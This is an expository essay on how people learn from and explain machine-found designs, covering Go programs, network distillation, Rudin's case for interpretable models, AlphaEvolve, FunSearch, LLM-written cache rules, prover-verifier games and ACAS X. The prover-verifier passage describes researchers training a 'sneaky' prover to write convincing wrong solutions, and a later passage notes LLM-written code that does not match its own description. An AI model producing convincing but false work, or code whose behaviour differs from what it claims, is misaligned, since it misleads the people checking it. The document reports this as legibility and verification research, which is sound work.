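People can also learn from a program by studying its games, without examining its network. The best evidence comes from Go, because professionals have kept records of their games for decades. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, comparing the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred one. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and similar programs appeared.

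Players could have done this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory would help little. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games had departed from every earlier game on record. Players also became better at answering opponents' moves that KataGo did not recommend.

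They also became better at experimenting. Before 2016, the first novel move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality scale. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes of improvement, but two further pieces of evidence make the programs a likely cause. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The players improved after they could run their own programs and follow the reasoning behind a move, rather than when they could only see AlphaGo's moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment in which players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while professionals with access did.

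The improvement was modest. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 750,000 moves. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the average move in that study improved by just over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Professional Go players are still far weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a gap of almost 1,300 points, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Players have learned a lot from programs that nobody can fully explain, but a player limited to what people understand would still be much weaker than those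 programs.

Go players may also find it unusually easy to learn from machines, because they can ask a program about any position and get an answer immediately. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-found strategies changing how people solve problems.

### Turning a network into rules

Unlike teaching a grandmaster one of AlphaZero's ideas, distillation produces a working replacement for the original system, so engineers can measure how much performance they lose by using it.

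Metis, a program that Zili Meng and colleagues described in 2020, turns neural networks that control internet traffic into decision trees. A tree might ask, for instance, whether the viewer has more than ten seconds of video in reserve. One of the networks that Metis imitated was Pensieve, the video-quality controller from the Puffer trial. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Run the network on many recorded connections and note what it chooses in each situation.
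2. Train a tree to make the same choices, giving extra weight to moments when a bad choice would do the most harm.
3. Let the tree choose, and have the network supply the right answer whenever the tree ends up somewhere the network would not have gone. Add these cases to the training data and train the tree again.
4. Remove branches that make little difference.

The third step matters because a small mistake can lead the tree into situations that never came up while the network was controlling the system. Without examples of what to do in those situations, the tree could make one mistake after another.

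The trees performed within about 2 per cent of the original networks. How serious that is depends on how much better the network was than the human design:

share of gain lost = (network's score − tree's score) ÷ (network's score − human design's score)

Pensieve had scored between 12 and 25 per cent higher than the best earlier method in its designers' tests. If that human-designed method scores 100 and Pensieve 112, a tree that is 2 per cent worse than Pensieve scores about 110 and loses almost a fifth of the gain. If Pensieve scores 125, the tree loses only a tenth. If a network were only 3 per cent better than the human design, the same 2 per cent loss would remove about two-thirds of the gain.

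A good imitation also copies the original's faults. Pensieve did worse than the simple rule BBA on Puffer, and a tree that made nearly the same choices would probably have done worse too. But the tree can make a fault easier to find. Meng and colleagues noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six quality levels, even when one of them suited the connection.

People may still have trouble understanding such a tree. The one for Pensieve had about 200 endpoints, roughly as many as Remy's tables had rules. But an engineer can follow the questions that led to a particular choice. Finding out whether engineers can understand the whole tree would require giving them a prediction test like the one for the handcrafted chess evaluation.

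In 2022 Sharan and colleagues distilled Aurora, an early neural network for congestion control, into a small tree with a short formula at the end of each branch. The branches separate network conditions, and the formulas set the change in sending rate. In simulations and on emulated networks, the formulas did as well as the neural networks they were compared with, and often better. They may sometimes have done better because a short formula can't copy every accidental quirk of a neural network.

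If that result holds up elsewhere, engineers who insist on readable rules would give up nothing compared with Aurora. They might still have needed Aurora to find the formulas, because people had not found them on their own. The formulas would also need testing on shared links, where Aurora behaved badly.

Krenn's group has tried to avoid the imitation step by getting rules directly from the search. In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn says that understanding his programs' quantum experiments often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". His group therefore trained a language model to write a short Python program that generates a family of experiments, from small cases to larger ones. A physicist can read the program and see which parts of the design repeat. A program that works for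 every size must also capture some general pattern, while a single design might work for reasons that apply only to it.

Even when people can read a machine-found rule, they may not know why it works. A machine-learning model produced a formula for the density of dark matter clumps, and it fits the data better than the formula people had written. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whose group found it, told Quanta Magazine that it describes the data very well but is "lacking the story about how you get there". Astronomers can calculate with the formula but have little basis for judging whether it would hold in conditions the data didn't include.

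### Delay, effort and completeness

Mathematical proofs are much easier to explain afterwards. In early November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most inputs to certain problems. Later that month, Scott Aaronson (2026), who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A proof has to give a reason for each step, so the experts had an argument to follow, while Thompson and Layzell had only a circuit to work from.

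| Machine-found result | Delay | Effort | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | About 3 years | Two researchers, using probes, simulations and a rebuilt copy | Nearly everything except the core of the timing |
| General-purpose gravitational-wave detector | Months | A research group, after automatic simplification | How a simplified version works |
| AlphaZero | About 7 years | Six researchers and four grandmasters | A few ideas that players could use |
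| Pensieve | About 3 years | Mostly automatic | A readable imitation that scored within about 2% |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Less than a month | Experts in the field | The whole argument |

The delays only roughly measure how long an explanation takes, because they include time when nobody was working on one. Such time probably makes up most of the seven years between AlphaZero's first results and the grandmaster study. The table also leaves out failed attempts, since researchers rarely publish papers about designs they couldn't explain.

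Size doesn't fully account for the differences. The tone circuit had only 32 working cells, but Thompson and Layzell still couldn't completely explain it, because part of how it worked depended on the chip's physics rather than its wiring. The detectors were larger, but a simulator included all the physics that affected their scores, so Krenn and colleagues could remove any part, or make a mirror infinitely heavy, and see what changed. Thompson and Layzell had no working simulation, and connecting a probe sometimes stopped the circuit from working.

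Distillation has a practical advantage when designs change often. If a video company retrains its controller every month, a hand-made explanation that takes three years will describe a network the company stopped using long ago. A program like Metis can produce a new tree after each retraining, although an engineer still has to read it.

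## Requiring an understandable design before deployment

A company with a new controller that outperforms its old rules can deploy the controller now and try to explain it later, perhaps by distilling it into readable rules. It can also keep the old rules until somebody has explained the new controller, or have its engineers search only among designs that people can read. Restricting the search to readable designs has become much more practical since language models became able to write programs. It also gives some of the most direct measurements of how much performance people lose by requiring designs they can understand.

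### Rudin's case against explaining later

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should not rely on after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. By an explanation, she means a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. It can't match the original in every case, because then the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

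An imitation can also make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race can stand in for them in a simple formula.

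Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, the share of forms with at least one error is:

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73 per cent

Rudin would use models that people can read from the start. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules for the same task. Its list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest cost:

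cost = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The user chooses λ. Setting it to 0.01 means accepting one extra error per hundred cases in exchange for one fewer rule.

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about machine-found designs, because experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid is better evidence. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more. The most accurate models the team ended up with were short and readable.

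The strongest reply to Rudin is that her results come mostly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and don't hold for every task. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage at recognising images. In 2025, an opaque model was also clearly ahead at forecasting hurricane tracks three days out.

Rudin's own proposals allow for such cases. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performed equally well. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Many of the famous machine-found designs still lack this comparison.

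### One line of code for Google's data centres

Google's Borg system decides which machine should run each job in the company's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory, its remaining processors may sit idle. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code evolution system, looked for a better way to rank the machines. It tested candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the winner, which amounts to one formula:

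score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the same share for memory. Borg chooses the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 64 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
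| 20 cores, 80 gigabytes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The two ratios add up to 2 when the job needs equal shares of both resources, and to more when it doesn't. The formula therefore steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave much of the other unused. The terms c and m on their own favour machines with plenty of free capacity.

Even this code can mislead a hasty reader, because the names of the two shares, "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", suggest what the job would leave over. Anyone who trusted those names would conclude that the formula favors nearly full machines, when it favors emptier ones. Working through an example reveals the mistake in minutes, but it doesn't show why the four terms should have equal weight.

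The formula beat Google's existing rule on workloads the search hadn't used, and Google installed it across its fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the formula had been in use for over a year.

The team chose this code over a deep reinforcement learning approach. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If so, Google lost no performance by choosing a readable rule. But the paper reports no scores for the rejected approach, so outsiders can't tell how much effort the team put into it.

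Google also took little risk. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job and scores only those, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send the job to an unsuitable machine.

### Packing rules that were readable but hard to predict

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, shows that much about a program can remain unclear even when it is only a few lines long. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on bin packing, where a program has to place items of different sizes, as each arrives, into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch asked a language model for about a million pieces of code and kept improving the ones that packed best. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than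 a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used only 0.03 per cent more.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested that claim by trying to understand its bin-packing rules. They worked out one rule, a long list of if-statements, fairly easily. The rule from the test above was much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin from squares and cubes, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list.

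Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from the code what the rule would do, so they ran it beside a simpler rule on 50,000 items and studied where the two disagreed. If an item would fill a bin exactly, the rule usually put it there. Otherwise it chose a bin that would still have more than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code, or opened a new bin if there wasn't one.

The threshold makes sense once somebody has found it. Few of the items were smaller than 20 units, so a smaller gap would probably stay empty. Herrmann and Pallez turned this idea into a rule with two adjustable numbers:

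- If the item would leave a gap of at most a, put it in the bin with the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, put it in a bin where it would leave a gap larger than b.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

On this task, with a = 1 and b = 21, this readable rule used 0.12 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's opaque one and 3.39 per cent fewer than best fit. Tuning the two numbers took minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed may have helped them, so FunSearch may deserve some credit for the simpler rule.

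An engineer who knows why the rule works can also tell when it will fail. If many small items arrive, the rule avoids gaps that those items could have filled. If there are few items in total, it may leave bins partly empty for items that never come. FunSearch's rules have similar weaknesses. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five rules written by language models on many kinds of packing problem, and Herrmann and Pallez cite it as evidence that such rules often do badly outside a narrow range of problems. An engineer using the two-number rule can choose new values of a and b for each kind of problem.

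Reading code helped more directly in one of FunSearch's mathematical searches. The search was for large cap sets, which are collections of points on a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. FunSearch raised the proven lower limit on that growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code it produced treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the solution had a matching symmetry. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry and raised the limit to 2.2202.

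More than four-fifths of the improvement came after the researchers had read the code and narrowed the search. Restricting a search can therefore help it find a better design in the time available.

### Constants that nobody can explain

Engineers now use language models to write policies for caches and networks in much the same way. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that a small language model wrote to decide what a cache should discard. One of the best rules scores every object and discards the one with the lowest score. An object gains 20 points for each request, and loses one point for every 300 units of time since the last request and one for every 500 units of size. The rule then adds or subtracts fixed amounts. For example, it subtracts 25 points if the object is larger than three-quarters of the others.

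Any programmer can see that the rule favours small, popular, recently used objects, but nobody has explained why it should divide by 300 instead of 200. The exact number may not matter. Herrmann and Pallez found that several combinations of their two thresholds packed about equally well. If neighbouring values work as well as the chosen one, an engineer doesn't need a reason for the exact value. But if a small change ruins performance, the number probably depends on some detail of the data, which the engineer should identify before relying on the rule.

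A more worrying problem is that the code may not do what people think it does. Dwivedula and colleagues say that one line of the cache rule penalises old objects. As printed, the line checks whether the time of an object's last request is less than a typical age, so it compares a timestamp with a duration. Suppose the clock reads 500,000 and the typical age is 20,000. An object last requested at time 100,000 is very old, but 100,000 is not less than 20,000, so the object is not penalised. Unless the variable's name is misleading, the line does almost nothing for most of the recording, yet the rule still scored well.

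*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) reports a similar experience from asking three language models for rules to control video streaming. Two of the models sometimes wrote rules that the measurements didn't support, or code that didn't match its description. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations therefore also applies to code comments. An engineer has to check what the code does, preferably by predicting its output on new cases before running it.

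The cache rules performed well but unevenly. Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight searches, each on a different recording of real storage traffic, and each search produced a rule that matched or beat 14 existing methods on its own recording. The rule described above beat all of them on 48 per cent of 105 recordings, but on average it did slightly worse than GDSF, a human-designed formula from 1998. The eight searches cost about $7 in language-model fees, so a company could afford a separate rule for every cache. None of the 14 methods was a neural network, so the results don't show how much performance a company would lose by insisting on readable code.

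Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEFORGE*, come closer to that comparison. Their system wrote 10,687 policies for the small, fast cache inside a processor. On programs that use a lot of memory, its best policies let the processor complete 2.7 per cent more instructions per clock cycle than it did with Hawkeye, a policy that learns from past behaviour. The gain was 7.9 per cent over MPPPB, which combines many signals with learned weights. Mhapsekar and colleagues call their policies explainable because they are written as code and the system records every revision. They don't report a test of whether engineers can predict what the policies will do. Their main comparison also leaves out Mockingjay, a newer policy that they discuss.

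Other gains range from tiny to large. The system in *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) rewrote rules for sending data over a network and did 27 per cent better than BBR with its default settings, though tuning BBR might have achieved some of that gain. *AgentServeSim* (2026) reports that scheduling code written by a language model cut the average time to finish a job, compared with hand-written rules, by 0.5 per cent on one problem and 2.8 per cent on another. The program for the second problem takes the square root of the service a job has already received. A reader can see that this makes differences between long-running jobs count for less, but not why a square root works better than a logarithm.

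### Code and neural networks on the same task

Direct comparisons between readable code and neural networks are rare. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. A language model repeatedly rewrote a control program, using reports of how earlier versions had failed. Reinforcement learning trained a neural network with about 10,000 weights. Each method used about a million simulation steps.

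| Controller | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −200 | 0% |
| Neural network | 214 | 60% |
| 59-line program | 144 | 70% |

The program is easy to follow. At high altitude, for instance, it fires the main engine if the spacecraft is falling faster than a set speed, and otherwise corrects any tilt. It earned 70 fewer points on average than the network but landed successfully more often, because it tended to do either very well or very badly.

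The program improved on the random controller's reward by 344 points and the network improved on it by 414, so the program achieved 83 per cent of the network's improvement. Guo and colleagues describe the program's reward as 67 per cent of the network's, but that percentage means little because rewards can be negative. The landing rates are less certain. If they come from the ten landings that the researchers used to score each program, the two controllers differ by a single landing. The network also used default training settings, so tuning might have widened the gap in reward.

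Extending the search from about 45 language model calls to 200 more than doubled the program's average reward and cut its length from 80 lines to 59.

He and Liu tested readable rules against a neural network for only one part of their streaming system, choosing which of five existing controllers sets the video quality. Three of those controllers are themselves neural networks. The rules are a short set of if-then statements based on recent connection speed and how much video the viewer has in reserve. When the service reaches a new kind of communications network, a language model revises the rules. The system accepts a revision only if, in a simulated replay on every communications network served so far, the average quality score rises by at least 0.01 and no network's score falls more than 0.01 below its previous best.

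Across nine collections of network recordings, the revised rules scored 1.79, compared with 1.66 for the best single controller. A small neural network that chose among the same five controllers scored 1.52 when He and Liu retrained it without the replay test and 1.50 with it, so the readable rules were better at choosing the controller. But an ordinary evolutionary search that revised the rules without a language model reached 1.77, so the rule format and the replay test probably mattered more than the language model. The rules also often hand control to a neural network that nobody can explain, so an engineer can understand only part of the system.

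Researchers can also recover rules from a model that makes network decisions itself. *CCA Reimagined* recorded the sending rates a language model chose and asked another model, GPT-5, to summarise the choices as an algorithm. The rules increase the rate only when no packets are being resent, delays are stable and throughput isn't falling. They match the recorded choices closely, but GPT-5 wrote them after the language-model controller had been built.

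### The legibility tax in mathematical solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems with known answers to measure the "legibility tax", the accuracy a language model loses when its solutions must be legible. They call a solution legible if somebody can check it easily, even without knowing how the model found it. This is a weaker requirement than being able to predict how a design will behave in new conditions.

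Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose substantially, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. They had the most trouble with problems that the model itself often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

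The researchers then tried a training method with two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether they are correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

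The sneaky prover stops the verifier from relying on superficial signs of a good solution, such as a confident tone. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors became better at judging its solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The tax is how much less accurate they still were than solutions from the model trained only on correctness.

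The method worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor training settings might explain those failures.

They also suggest avoiding the tax by letting the model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for the reader. Later work (2026) on decoupled prover-verifier games takes this approach. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. Rudin's objection has less force here. The rewritten solution may be unfaithful to how the first model found the answer, but that doesn't matter if every step is valid. Unfaithfulness would matter for a parole score, which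 has no proof that a reader could check.

### ACAS X: understood costs and an opaque table

In aircraft collision avoidance, regulators have accepted a design that people only partly understand. Airliners have long carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Work on it began in the 1970s, and it has prevented several collisions, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Engineers wrote its decision rules by hand and revised them over many years. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated.

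To make the table, engineers describe a situation using a few numbers, including the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed and the time until they come close horizontally. They also assign costs. A near collision has a very high cost, an alert has a low one, and reversing earlier advice falls in between. The computer then works backwards in time, much as a program builds a chess endgame table:

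expected cost of advice = its immediate cost + average expected cost of what may happen next

In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation and uses a table calculated in advance to choose the advice with the lowest expected penalty. Engineers can explain the penalties, the model of how aircraft move and the calculation, but they can't give a separate reason for each of the table's many entries. If the system alerts pilots too often, the engineers raise the penalty for an alert and recalculate the table.

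Engineers judged the results by simulating large numbers of encounters. They used two main measures, because a system could easily do well on one by doing badly on the other. One is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it

The other measure is how often the system alerts pilots. In an invented example, a system might cut near collisions from 100 to 10 in 1,000 dangerous encounters, a risk ratio of 0.1. But if it also interrupts thousands of safe flights, pilots may stop trusting it. In simulations during development, ACAS X could reduce both near collisions and alerts compared with TCAS.

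Researchers also proved mathematically when each kind of ACAS X advice is safe, given assumptions about how quickly pilots respond, and compared the results with the table's advice. In a development version, they found conflicts that simulation alone could have missed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* extends such proofs to cases where the two pilots' actions interfere with each other because each sees the situation differently. These proofs apply to a simplified model of flight, so they add to the simulations but can't replace them.

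RTCA has since published minimum performance standards for the airliner version, and in 2022 EUROCONTROL, the European agency, published a validation report on a proposed change to that version. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how such systems win regulators' acceptance, lists both documents. Regulators could accept an opaque table because the task was narrow, the penalties used to compute it were explicit, and engineers could simulate a huge number of encounters before anyone flew with it.

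### Which tasks should wait for an explanation

Waiting for an explanation has a cost, because people go without a better design in the meantime. It is worth waiting when:

chance of a hidden fault × chance that study reveals it × damage avoided > monthly benefit × months of delay

Suppose a new design saves $1 million a month and explaining it would take six months, so waiting would cost $6 million in lost savings. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault that testing missed, and explaining the design would reveal half of such faults, waiting has a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a failure. The damage from a failure would have to exceed $240 million to justify the delay.

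Google's scheduling formula would fall far short of that. Engineers could quickly go back to the old rule, and a poor choice of machine wastes only some computing capacity, so they could safely have installed an opaque rule and studied it afterwards. Installing a design like this on a few machines first makes more sense than waiting for a full explanation.

A fault in a collision-avoidance system can cause a crash, which nobody can undo. Good checks can still justify using a design that people only partly understand, because they make a hidden fault less likely. These checks need simulations that include the rare encounters that matter most and proofs that rest on realistic assumptions about pilots. If engineers can't test those assumptions well, they have a stronger reason to insist on understanding the design before deployment.

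Delay can also lead to deaths. A weather service that waited years to understand a more accurate hurricane model before using it would issue worse warnings in the meantime. Using the model sooner is fairly safe because forecasters can overrule it and soon see how accurate its forecasts were.

Courts have much less chance to learn from their mistakes. If a judge keeps someone in prison because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. The court also can't give back the time if the score was wrong. On Rudin's evidence, a court could predict arrests about as well with three readable rules, so it would have little reason to use an opaque score.
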